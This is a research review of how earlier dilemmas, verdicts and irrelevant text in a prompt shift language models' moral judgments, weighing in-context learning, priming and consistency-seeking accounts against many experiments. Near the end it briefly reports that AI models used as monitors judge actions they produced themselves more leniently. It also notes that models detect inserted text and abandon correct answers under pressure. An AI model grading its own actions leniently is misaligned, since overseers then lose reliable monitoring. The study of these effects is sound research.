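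However, there were exceptions, including several datasets for detecting hate speech. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) followed up and found that the importance of correct labels varied greatly between tasks and was highest for a hate-speech dataset. Deciding whether a comment is hateful is closer to moral judgment than most tasks in this literature, so the exceptions may be a better guide to moral judgments than the average result.

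Bigelow and colleagues later gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically swapped. The model learned the swapped labels, but it needed many more examples than it did for the personas.

Another early finding was majority-label bias, in which GPT-3 favoured whichever label was most common among its examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, looked for this bias in a model that marks other models' answers. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept the answers fixed and changed the verdicts in the judge's four examples. On the first of their two datasets, human markers accepted 56.5% of the answers, and the judge's rates were:

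| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58.0% |
| Two of each (two sets of examples) | 55.5% and 55.0% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86.0% |

In the second dataset too, mostly-"yes" examples raised acceptance sharply, but mostly-"no" examples did not lower it. This is hard to explain with a simple evidence account, since an equal shift in log-odds towards "no" would have brought acceptance down to about 20%. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so mostly-"no" examples must first cancel that lean. But the judge accepted only about 55% of answers with balanced examples, so acceptance had plenty of room to fall.

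Each unbalanced mix was tested with only one set of examples, and the mostly-"yes" set also contained a different mix of question types. In tests with a single example, though, acceptance was higher after a "yes" than after a "no". If the one-sided effect is real, it is the opposite of the trolley results for people, whose disapproval carries over more readily than their approval.

Early work also described recency bias, a pull towards the labels of the last few examples, and found that reordering examples could change accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points. In newer models, Li and colleagues measured a typical change of about two points. They also found that the best order for one set of mathematics problems gave only average results on another, so no order seems to be good in general.

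### Order should not matter, but it does

In the simplest Bayesian account, the order of the examples has no effect, because each example multiplies the odds by some factor and factors can be multiplied in any order. If a prompt contains a "no" to Push and a "yes" to a lifeboat case, the answer to Switch should be the same whichever comes first. Bigelow and colleagues' formula doesn't depend on order either, because it contains only the number of examples.

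Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) turned this into a formal objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Observations are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, as with flips of the same coin. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti connects exchangeability to Bayesian inference. Under mild conditions, a predictor that treats observations as exchangeable behaves as if it were inferring a hidden quantity, and a Bayesian predictor of independent observations must treat them as exchangeable.

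Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which researchers can test. Suppose a model is given the results of 50 coin flips and generates further flips itself before predicting again. Averaged over many such continuations, its prediction must stay the same, because the generated flips add no new information.

Falck and colleagues ran this test on models up to GPT-4. Most models passed with 50 real coin flips and short continuations, but more failed when the continuations were longer. Failures also occurred with numbers drawn from a bell curve and with short texts about symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

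More recent models are still sensitive to order in moral questions. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, one argument for an action and one against it. Swapping their order changed the moral judgment in 13% to 22% of instances, depending on the model. The study varied the order of arguments within a dilemma, so it doesn't show how much the order of separate dilemmas would matter.

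The main reply is that a predictor can break the exact rule and still come close to Bayesian predictions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much worse Qwen2.5 models predict random symbols than an ideal Bayesian. After 256 coin-flip symbols, the gap was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7B model and 0.011 for the 14B model, compared with the one bit of information in a fair coin flip. They also proved that averaging a model's predictions over different orders never gives a larger gap than using a single order chosen at random.

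They traced much of the order effect to the numbers that mark each token's position in the prompt. When they restarted the numbering at each example, the variation between orders fell to about a twenty-first of its former size. The same change badly hurt performance on a task in which the first example had a special meaning. So at least some order sensitivity comes from position information that models need for other tasks.

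This reply is good evidence about coin flips, but someone who asks a model about Switch sends one prompt with one order, so an average over all the other orders doesn't help them.

Another reply is that older evidence may deserve less weight. Gupta and colleagues gave models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which weighs all flips equally, didn't match the models' predictions well. A version that shrinks the weight of earlier flips at every step matched them much better. In the best fit for Llama-3.1-8B, a flip three steps before the latest kept 68% of its weight, compared with only 10% for the instruction-tuned version.

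Discounting earlier cases makes sense if the hidden concept can change partway through, as the coin did. In a conversation about dilemmas, the latest verdict may also be the best guide to what the user wants now. But researchers who choose a separate discount for each model after seeing its answers can fit almost any recency effect. They would still have trouble fitting the opposite pattern. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) reports that an irrelevant number biased older models' estimates more when it came early in a passage.

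Wu and colleagues also argue that order effects are unavoidable in any model that reads from left to right. But their proof assumes much of this conclusion, because it takes for granted that a model's output depends on position as well as content. At least some models also learn to rely little on order when it is uninformative. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Shuffling earlier trials hardly changed their predictions in a task where order carried no information, but did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

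### A good fit is not a mechanism

A formula can predict a model's behaviour without describing what happens inside it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), for example, reports a Bayesian model that predicted networks' behaviour well throughout their training without access to their weights. Bigelow and colleagues' formula gives an S-shaped curve with a few adjustable numbers, and other processes could produce the same curve. The curve would look identical if each earlier case left some idea slightly more active and the effects added up with diminishing returns.

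Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the original Bayesian theorem concerns an ideal predictor trained on artificial text under particular assumptions, not ordinary prompts. Gupta and colleagues also state that they are not claiming that language models are explicitly Bayesian.

The best reply comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity. Chlon and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Qwen2.5-7B that tracked how many of each symbol the prompt contained. They copied this pattern from one prompt into the model's processing of a second prompt with different counts. This moved the second prompt's prediction 85% to 88% of the way to the first prompt's, while copying random patterns of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore uses something like a running count, which is what a Bayesian needs for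 this task.

Activation steering offers weaker support. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the log-odds by an amount that didn't depend on the number of examples, as expected if examples and steering both affect the same quantity. This pattern didn't hold under strong steering, and in one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Neither experiment involved moral dilemmas, and a count of coin flips is far simpler than a moral outlook. There is also evidence that models can infer a concept and then fail to use it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models a series of film ratings by one user. The models had to work out which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. This table gives the average distance from the ideal Bayesian answer for two of the models, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the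 worst possible:

| Model | User's type | User's next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger model was better at identifying the type but much worse at predicting the rating, even though in the formula with the sum over concepts, a better estimate of $p(c\mid x)$ should normally improve the answer. So with dilemmas, a model might correctly identify the outlook behind earlier verdicts, and even describe it when asked, but not apply it to the next case.

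Samanta and colleagues also found that evidence about a coin usually moved predictions in the right direction, but too little in small models and often too far in larger ones. The direction of a shift is therefore a fairer test of the in-context learning explanation than its exact size.

### What the explanation predicts

If earlier cases work as evidence about how to answer, the verdict should matter more than the story. Changing the verdict on Push from "no" to "yes" should reverse the shift in Switch, and presenting Push without a verdict should have little effect. The shift should also be larger the better the verdict distinguishes between possible moral outlooks. Approving of Push should shift the answer more than condemning a pointless killing, which is wrong on nearly every outlook.

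If the model treats earlier cases as evidence about how to answer, who gave the verdict should make little difference. A "no" in a worked example written by the user and a "no" under the model's own label both show how to answer dilemmas in this prompt. A model might still weight them somewhat differently, for example if it learned in training that the assistant's turns are a better guide to the assistant's next turn. But a large effect that appeared only for the model's own answers would favour the consistency-seeking explanation.

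More examples that agree with each other should produce a larger shift, though each added example should matter less than the one before. If longer histories didn't produce larger shifts, that would count against the explanation. Reordering the same examples should matter less than changing their verdicts, and if order does matter, the most recent cases should usually count most. If the model gives an answer close to 0% or 100% of the time without examples, that percentage should barely change until the examples are numerous or very informative.

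If this explanation is right, the later judgment should usually move towards the earlier verdicts. It could move away from them if the examples suggest a judge who grades each case relative to the last, or who approves of a fixed share of cases, but a single verdict gives little reason to infer either. Telling the model that the earlier verdicts came from an unrelated exercise with different rules should weaken the effect, because they would no longer be evidence about how to answer the present question. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it should sometimes state a rule inferred from the examples.

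## The priming explanation: earlier cases make some considerations more active

The priming explanation predicts that the story of Push, even without a verdict, will change models' answers to Switch. A model computes its answer from everything in the prompt, so a description of someone pushing a man to his death affects the internal activity that produces the answer. Activity that represents killing, or using a person as a tool, may still be strong when the model processes the worker on the side track, and that worker's death may then have more influence on the answer. If models use earlier cases only as worked examples, the story alone should hardly change their answers, because without a verdict it doesn't show how to answer the next dilemma.

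This explanation doesn't require the model to work out what the author of the prompt wants. It also fits the experiment in which people who only read the transplant case lowered their ratings of Switch as much as people who also judged it. It allows for shifts in either direction, including the contrast in the lifeboat study, because the effect depends on which consideration the earlier case makes more active.

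### Ideas, tone and response words

An earlier dilemma could prime ideas, such as harm or duty. It could also prime an emotional tone, so that an unpleasant story makes the next judgment harsher, or a response word, so that a "no" in the prompt makes another "no" more likely whatever the question is.

These kinds of priming lead to different predictions when the earlier text carries no verdict:

| What the text primes | Push story without a verdict | Unpleasant story with no moral content | Unrelated text containing "no" |
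|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Less approval of Switch | No change | No change |
| Emotional tone | Less approval of Switch | Less approval of Switch | No change |
| Response words | No change | No change | More "no" answers |

An exemplar in which the answer to Push is "No" combines all three kinds of priming, so we can't tell which kind caused a shift that follows it. For people, tone is the least likely cause, since unpleasant stories didn't change their ratings of Switch.

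### Words that reappear

The most direct evidence of priming in models concerns single words. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, asked models to complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of". When "Japan is in Asia" came first, "Asia" became more probable as the answer. A single random word placed earlier in the prompt, such as "Promotion", also became more probable. These words usually started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt could make them 10 to 100 times more probable. Niu and colleagues call this effect contextual entrainment.

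They then looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning a wrong city normally moved it from about 1,757th place to 38th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. With the 36 heads switched off, it rose only to about 1,290th.

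Turning the heads off barely reduced the model's ability to learn from examples. After five examples of corrected spelling, the right answer was among the model's top three 99.0% of the time with the heads on and 98.4% with them off. For translation, the figures were 98.6% and 97.2%. So in this model, repeating words and learning from examples depend at least partly on different components.

The effect on "yes" and "no" is probably much smaller than a factor of 10. Both words start with high probabilities, and a question that ends "Answer yes or no" already contains them, so an earlier verdict adds only one more copy of one of them.

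Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models. Some of their prompts contained an opinion about one topic, such as immigrant neighbours, followed by a question about another, such as the importance of family. The earlier sentence became a more probable answer even though it didn't fit the question. This effect was weaker in larger models, but the context had more influence on the probability of other answers. If repeated words caused most of the shift in moral verdicts, larger models should shift less.

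### Reusing a sentence form

Psychologists have studied priming most closely in grammar. English speakers can say "The girl gave the boy the ball" (the double-object form) or "The girl gave the ball to the boy" (the prepositional form). People who have just heard or read one form are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even if that sentence is about something else. This effect, called structural priming, is a good test case because the two forms mean the same thing and nobody has asked the speaker to repeat either.

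Psychologists have two main theories of why priming happens. According to transient activation theory, a form stays active for a short time after use and is therefore easier to use again. According to implicit learning theory, people constantly predict what they will hear and adjust their expectations when they are wrong. In this error-driven learning, larger errors cause larger adjustments. Some psychologists think both processes operate.

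The inverse frequency effect, in which a less expected sentence form primes more strongly than an expected one, distinguishes the theories. Error-driven learning predicts this effect, whereas leftover activation should be the same however surprising the sentence was.

A simple formula shows the difference. Let $b$ be a verb's bias towards the prepositional form, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $s$ be 1 if the earlier sentence uses that form and 0 if it uses the double-object form. The error is:

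$$e=b-s$$

When the error is negative, the shift should be towards the prepositional form. If a verb with a bias of 0.2 appears in that form, the error is −0.8. For a verb with a bias of 0.8, it is −0.2. If the shift is proportional to the error, the first sentence, which is more surprising, primes four times as strongly as the second.

### Do models learn from surprise?

Two studies from 2024 found signs of the inverse frequency effect in language models. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, measured how much more probable a sentence was when the sentence before it had the same form rather than the other form. Less expected sentences had more influence on the sentence that followed. Shared words were the strongest predictor of priming, including words like "the" and "to", which make little difference to priming in people.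 When the two sentences shared no words, only 26% to 38% of the items showed priming for both forms.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, compared models of different sizes using 22 verbs. GPT-2 showed structural priming but no inverse frequency effect. Llama 2 showed the effect inconsistently. GPT-3 showed it more clearly, but reliably only when the recipient was a pronoun, as in "gave her a book". They concluded that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this task.

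In the more recent *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven models complete sentences. The rarer double-object form gained more in relative terms, as the inverse frequency effect predicts, but the more common prepositional form gained more percentage points. For example, if a rare form rises from 2% to 6% and a common one from 20% to 30%, the common form gains more points, but the rare form gains about twice as much in log-odds (1.14 against 0.54). A study of moral verdicts that reports only percentage points could therefore miss a larger relative effect of surprising cases.

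Pucci and colleagues also found stronger priming when the new sentence began with a person from the earlier one. Completions that repeated the earlier sentence's form also repeated more of its words and meaning. Push and Switch share many surface details, including a runaway trolley and five people in danger, so shared wording may contribute to any effect of one on the other, as may shared moral structure.

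Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the two psychological processes inside models. They gave Llama-2-13B several sentences with the same verb and form, and recorded its internal activity at the verb of the last one. They averaged this activity over ten such sequences to get a steering vector, then added the vector to the model's activity as it processed a new sentence with nothing before it.

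Vectors from the middle and later layers reproduced ordinary structural priming, shifting the model towards the form in the original sentences. But they did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. Verbs that usually take the prepositional form pushed the model further towards that form, whereas error-driven learning predicts the opposite. The vectors did contain information about the error, and editing that information could change the model's preferences, but adding the unedited vectors didn't produce error-driven behaviour.

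Zhou and colleagues therefore propose matching each psychological theory to a part of in-context learning. Steering vectors resemble transient activation, while error-driven learning may correspond to a change in how the model processes later text, as if the prompt had slightly adjusted its weights. The second match is more speculative, because the experiment shows only that their steering vectors lack the effect. The researchers took the vectors at the verb, before the model had reached the words that reveal the sentence's form, and they acknowledge that the error might emerge later.

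### Where priming and in-context learning overlap

If priming is a kind of error-driven learning, the priming and in-context learning explanations partly overlap. Zhou and colleagues (2024) broaden the term "in-context learning" to cover any influence of the prompt on later text. Under that definition, all priming in a prompt is in-context learning, and any remaining disagreement is about terminology.

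Both explanations also predict that surprising verdicts will have large effects. A "yes" to Push is unexpected, so it should produce a large prediction error, and it is also strong evidence that the author counts lives. A larger shift after "yes" than after "no" would therefore fit either explanation.

The remaining disagreement is whether the shift depends on the earlier case being evidence about how to answer. If so, a story without a verdict should have little effect, and so should a verdict that the prompt attributes to an unrelated exercise with different rules. If the earlier case works by priming, both should still shift the answer. A bizarre story without a verdict would be a useful test because it is surprising but gives no evidence about which answers the prompt calls for.

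### Sixty moral distractors

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant material changes moral judgments. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, each set split evenly into positive, neutral and negative items. In one positive text, "you" enjoy a quiet breakfast with the newspaper. In a neutral one, you brush hairspray out of your hair after a party. In a negative one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a train station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from their usual duties.

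They put the texts before questions from three collections:

- **MoralChoice** has 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions. About half have a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, and the rest are real dilemmas.
- **Norm Bank** contains everyday actions, and the model says whether each is good, acceptable or wrong. The study used 500 of them.
- **r/AITA** is a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The study used 250 posts.

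In the clear MoralChoice scenarios, the four models chose the action that follows a moral rule over one that breaks it this often:

| Model | No added text | Positive text | Neutral text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

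Shaw and colleagues report a shift of over 30%, which is Llama's fall after negative texts (29.7 percentage points, or 31% of the starting value). But neutral texts also caused a fall of 20.5 points, and pleasant texts caused a slightly larger one. More than two-thirds of the fall after negative texts therefore has nothing to do with their unpleasantness. Most of the reported shift looks like general instability in a small model whose prompt has become longer and stranger.

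The fair test of emotional tone is to compare negative texts with neutral ones. All four models chose the rule-following option less often after negative texts, and Qwen's drop of 12.7 points is hard to explain by length alone. GPT-4.1 dropped only 0.9 points, but it started so close to 100% that even a large change in log-odds would look small. On the dilemmas without a clear answer, where there was more room for change, GPT-4.1 dropped 1.7 points and Qwen 5.5.

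The other two collections gave less consistent results. On Norm Bank, Qwen's rate of "wrong" judgments was 16.9% after neutral texts and 33.1% after negative ones, as tone priming predicts, but GPT-4.1's rate was slightly lower after negative texts than after neutral ones. On r/AITA, Qwen blamed the poster 48.5% of the time with no added text. The rate fell to 23.4% after positive texts, 22.1% after neutral ones and 12.4% after negative ones. The low rate after negative texts is hard to explain by tone priming, which should make judgments harsher, although Qwen did blame both sides more often after negative texts than after neutral ones. Images affected MoralChoice answers in the same way as texts, but much more weakly, with a difference of at most 1.6 points between negative and neutral images.

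Even where tone seems to matter, the cause may be an inference about a character, which is closer to the in-context learning explanation than to priming. The added texts describe things that happen to "you", and the MoralChoice questions are then about what you would do. A model could infer that a person who has just had an unpleasant experience would behave worse. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen reason before answering, its reasoning mentioned a roommate's messiness from the added text and included the suggestion that "maybe the user is in a bad mood".

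Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant details didn't reliably reduce the effect, and in Gemma and Llama the effect grew. This also fits priming better, because a process that doesn't depend on judging relevance should be hard to stop with an instruction. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

### Talking about the weather

More capable models seem less affected by irrelevant text. Tennant and colleagues tested four models in conversations where a simulated user added talk about the weather to a discussion of a moral dilemma. On average, none of the models changed its final advice. Relevant new facts moved the advice by up to 0.66 on a scale from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Writing the new material in capital letters to make it seem emotional had no effect.

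Small talk about the weather most resembles the neutral texts in the distractor study, which also hardly changed GPT-4.1's judgments in the MoralChoice scenarios. Together, these results suggest that Llama's collapse after a neutral text is a weakness of some small models. They don't rule out tone priming in stronger models, because small talk is mild and capital letters are a crude way to convey emotion. The finding also concerns average advice, so shifts in opposite directions on different dilemmas could have cancelled out.

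Neither study tests whether earlier text primes moral ideas. Talk about the weather doesn't bring up killing or duty, and Shaw and colleagues chose their texts to have as little moral content as possible. An earlier dilemma is full of moral content, so a model could be unaffected by talk about the weather and still judge Switch differently after reading Push.

### Predictions for moral dilemmas

If priming explains the shift, Push should lower approval of Switch even when the prompt gives no verdict on Push. Changing a supplied verdict from "no" to "yes" should not reverse the shift, because the story describes the same killing either way. It should also make little difference whether the user or the model appears to have given the verdict.

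Researchers can isolate the priming of response words by rewording the final question. After a "no" to Push, they could ask whether diverting the trolley is wrong, so that "no" expresses approval. If the model still answers "no" more often, it is repeating the word rather than the disapproval. This check matters for long runs of cases, where models can drift towards "no". Using different labels, such as "forbidden" for the earlier case and "yes" or "no" for the later one, should remove most of this priming while keeping the moral content.

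Emotional tone should carry over from any unpleasant story, whether or not it contains a dilemma. Testing this requires a comparison with a neutral story of the same length. Ideas should carry over only from stories that raise a relevant consideration, and more strongly if those stories also share characters and wording with the case being judged. A trolley case should therefore affect judgments of Switch more than the shark case does, even though the two have the same moral structure.

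An unusual dilemma should have more influence than a familiar one that raises the same ideas if error-driven learning, which depends on surprise, contributes to priming, but not if transient activation is the whole cause. In either case, an instruction to disregard the earlier story should have little effect. A model that explains its answer should more often mention the considerations that the story raised, but it won't necessarily cite the story or state a rule drawn from it.

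## The consistency-seeking explanation: a model tries to agree with its own earlier answers

According to the consistency-seeking explanation, a chat model that has already answered "no" to Push in a conversation leans towards a verdict on Switch that agrees with that answer, because the answer was its own. A person may similarly disapprove of both the push in Push and diverting the trolley in Switch to avoid having to explain the difference. If the cause were in-context learning or priming instead, somebody else's verdict should have about the same effect as the model's own.

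### Three things that look like consistency

A model that answers "no" to Push and then "no" to Switch could be doing any of these:

- **Repeating a pattern.** The last answer was "no", so another "no" becomes more likely, whatever the question.
- **Applying a principle.** The model gave a reason for its "no" to Push, and the same reason forbids diverting the trolley.
- **Protecting a commitment.** The model favours a verdict that agrees with the earlier one because it gave the earlier one itself.

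A model seeks consistency in the human sense only if it is protecting a commitment. In-context learning or the priming of response words can explain a repeated pattern, including a long run of "yes" or "no" answers to unrelated questions. A model can also apply a principle without being committed to it, just as a student can apply a textbook's rule without believing it. A principle the model has stated is relevant to this explanation only if the model follows it more closely than it would if someone else had stated it.

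### The argument and its evidence

The case for consistency-seeking in models rests on four premises:

1. Post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, mostly trains the model on the assistant's turns. The model may therefore treat text in those turns differently from other text.
2. A model can to some extent recognize text that it wrote.
3. Seeing its own earlier answer makes a model more confident in that answer, even though the answer gives it no new information.
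4. A verdict on one dilemma has implications for similar dilemmas, so a model that is more confident in its "no" to Push has more reason to say "no" to Switch.

If all four are true, a "no" from the model itself should lower its approval of Switch more than the same "no" from someone else.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides evidence for the first two premises. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 prompts, some its own and some from four other models. It was more certain about each next token when the text was its own, and putting the text in the assistant's turn increased its certainty further. The version without post-training and the smallest post-trained models, with about two billion weights, were almost equally certain about their own text and other text. This is evidence of recognition, but a model can be sure how a text continues without being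 inclined to agree with it.

The third premise has the most direct support. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second message told Gemma how accurate another model was and usually what that model had answered, and let Gemma change its own answer. (The other model was fictitious.) The researchers either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". In a further experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. This is how often the final answer differed from the first:

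| Apparent author of the first answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Showing Gemma the first answer made it stick to that answer only when the answer appeared to be its own. If anything, another model's answer is better evidence, because it may draw on information that Gemma lacks. A model that responded only to the evidence would therefore have stuck more closely to an answer that appeared to come from another model.

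Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma was just copying its first answer. They asked which of two numbers was even and, in some trials, replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the plainly wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer, so it was still processing the question.

The latitude experiment can't rule out in-context learning that simply gives extra weight to the assistant's turns.

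The fourth premise is the weakest. Gemma answered the same latitude question twice, and it could repeat its answer without working out what that answer implied for another city. For a "no" to Push to affect Switch, the model has to treat the two cases as similar enough for the same verdict to apply to both.

### Changing only the author

To test consistency-seeking with dilemmas, an experimenter can keep the Push story and the "no" the same and change only who appears to have said "no". The experimenter can also elicit the model's verdict on Push and then delete it before asking about Switch. This isn't possible with people, who remember what they said. The explanations make different predictions:

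| Source of the "no" to Push | In-context learning | Priming of ideas | Consistency-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Lower approval of Switch | Lower approval | Lower approval |
| The user, in a worked example | About the same shift | The same shift | Little or no shift |
| A stranger, in an unrelated exercise | Little shift | The same shift | Little or no shift |
| The model, but deleted afterwards | Little shift | The same shift | No shift |

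All three predict lower approval after the model's own "no", so an experiment with only that condition can't distinguish them.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, ran a related test of authorship, using seven models and multiple-choice knowledge questions. After a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written at their instruction in another session. In one condition, they didn't say who wrote the argument. In the other, they told the model in a note that it had produced the argument itself when asked the same question earlier.

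The models abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time without the note and 55.7% with it. The rate rose for all seven models, by between 0.5 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, which nearly always abandoned its correct answers even without the note, and 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

So the model gives an argument more weight when the argument is attributed to it. But the correct answer was also the model's own, given just before, and a drive to protect its commitments doesn't predict which of the two it should favor. The note also implies that the model once reached a different answer, which is a reason to doubt the correct one whether or not the model cares about consistency. No condition credited the argument to someone else, so naming any author might have had a similar effect.

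### When the experimenter writes the model's answer

An experimenter can control the earlier verdict by scripting it, but this complicates the test. A scripted one-word "No" is the same input as a real one, so its effect shows only what happens when an answer appears to be the model's own, which may be all an experimenter can show.

A longer answer contains more clues that the model didn't write it, and a verdict the model would never give is also a clue. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice inserted text. They collected low-stakes preferences, such as for indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model expressed consistently across seven rewordings. Then they inserted text in which the model seemed to take the opposite side. The inserted text was either a complete earlier reply or the start of the model's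 answer or reasoning.

When asked whether any of its text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of insertion. It never mistook its real answers for insertions. In 28% of the trials where the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, it returned to its usual preference but still identified the inserted reply as its own.

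Those trials are hard to explain as consistency-seeking, because the model accepted an answer as its own and then contradicted it. But the model may have detected that something was wrong without reporting it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from text in the prompt. A model might therefore compare the answer in the transcript with the one it was going to give.

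Scripting approval of Push is therefore risky for a model like GPT-4o, which never endorsed pushing in Himmelreich's tests. If its judgment of Switch didn't change, that could be because it doesn't seek consistency or because it didn't treat the approval as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that monitor AI systems' actions. They are most lenient towards actions they have just produced themselves, and the leniency shrinks or disappears when the action came from someone else.

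o3-mini is a better candidate because it endorsed pushing 71% of the time. Repeating the same prompt would produce both approvals and rejections written by the model itself. The experimenter could continue the conversation from each answer, then move the same text into the user's message to test whether its apparent author matters.

### Asking for a judgment halfway through

Another approach is to vary whether the model gives an earlier judgment. Bessis, Wills and colleagues did this in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), testing GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified criminal cases from Poland. Each case had one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The researchers varied which part came first and whether the model had to rate the defendant's guilt between them. After seeing both parts, the model always gave a final rating from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely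 guilty).

Each model gave 720 final ratings with instructions close to those in an earlier study of people. That study had collected 715 final ratings from judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and laypeople. These are the average final ratings:

| Last evidence and number of ratings | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence last, one rating | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| Innocence last, two ratings | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
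| Guilt last, one rating | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| Guilt last, two ratings | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |

All three groups gave more weight to the evidence they read last. This is an order effect within one case, so it doesn't directly show whether Push affects Switch. The extra judgment is more relevant because it gives the model an earlier verdict to stay consistent with.

When the evidence of innocence came first, the halfway rating was presumably low, and staying consistent with it should have kept the final rating low too. But the extra judgment raised the final rating in all three groups, by 1.27 points for GPT-4o, 0.33 for GPT-5.2 and 0.39 for people. When the evidence of guilt came first, staying consistent with a high halfway rating should have raised the final rating. Only GPT-4o's rose, by 0.70 points, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed and people's fell.

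GPT-4o gave higher ratings after an extra judgment whichever evidence came first, which looks more like a general upward shift than consistency with an earlier answer. People's ratings moved towards the latest evidence in both orders, the opposite of what consistency-seeking predicts.

The analysis covers only the final ratings, so it can't show whether each moved towards or away from the rating before it. Bessis and colleagues mention that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own earlier output, but didn't test this. They suggest replacing the halfway judgment with a question unrelated to guilt, which would show whether simply answering twice has the same effect.

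### Essays about Putin

The best-known evidence that a model seeks consistency comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view in the essay. The change is larger, or appears only, when they believe they chose to write it. People who were ordered to write the essay can point to the order as their reason for writing it.

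Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write a positive or negative essay about the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, or an essay on an unrelated topic. They then told it to ignore the essay and asked for its true opinion of Putin on four seven-point scales. In their second study, with 900 conversations, they ordered half of the essays outright. In the other half, they told the model that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. Here are the average opinions, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

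| Essay | Ordered | Choice offered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the model's opinions after writing positive essays and after writing negative ones was 1.76 when it had no choice and 2.32 when it had one, so about three-quarters of the larger gap appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that much of the shift may come from having a positive or negative text in the prompt, but they argue that this effect shouldn't depend on choice. They also asked another model, Claude 3.5, to rate the essays, and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice.

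In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times and varied whether the model or the user supplied the essay. The model's opinion of Putin shifted towards the essay's position in every version. The researchers concluded that the effect reflects sensitivity to context and doesn't require anything like a self.

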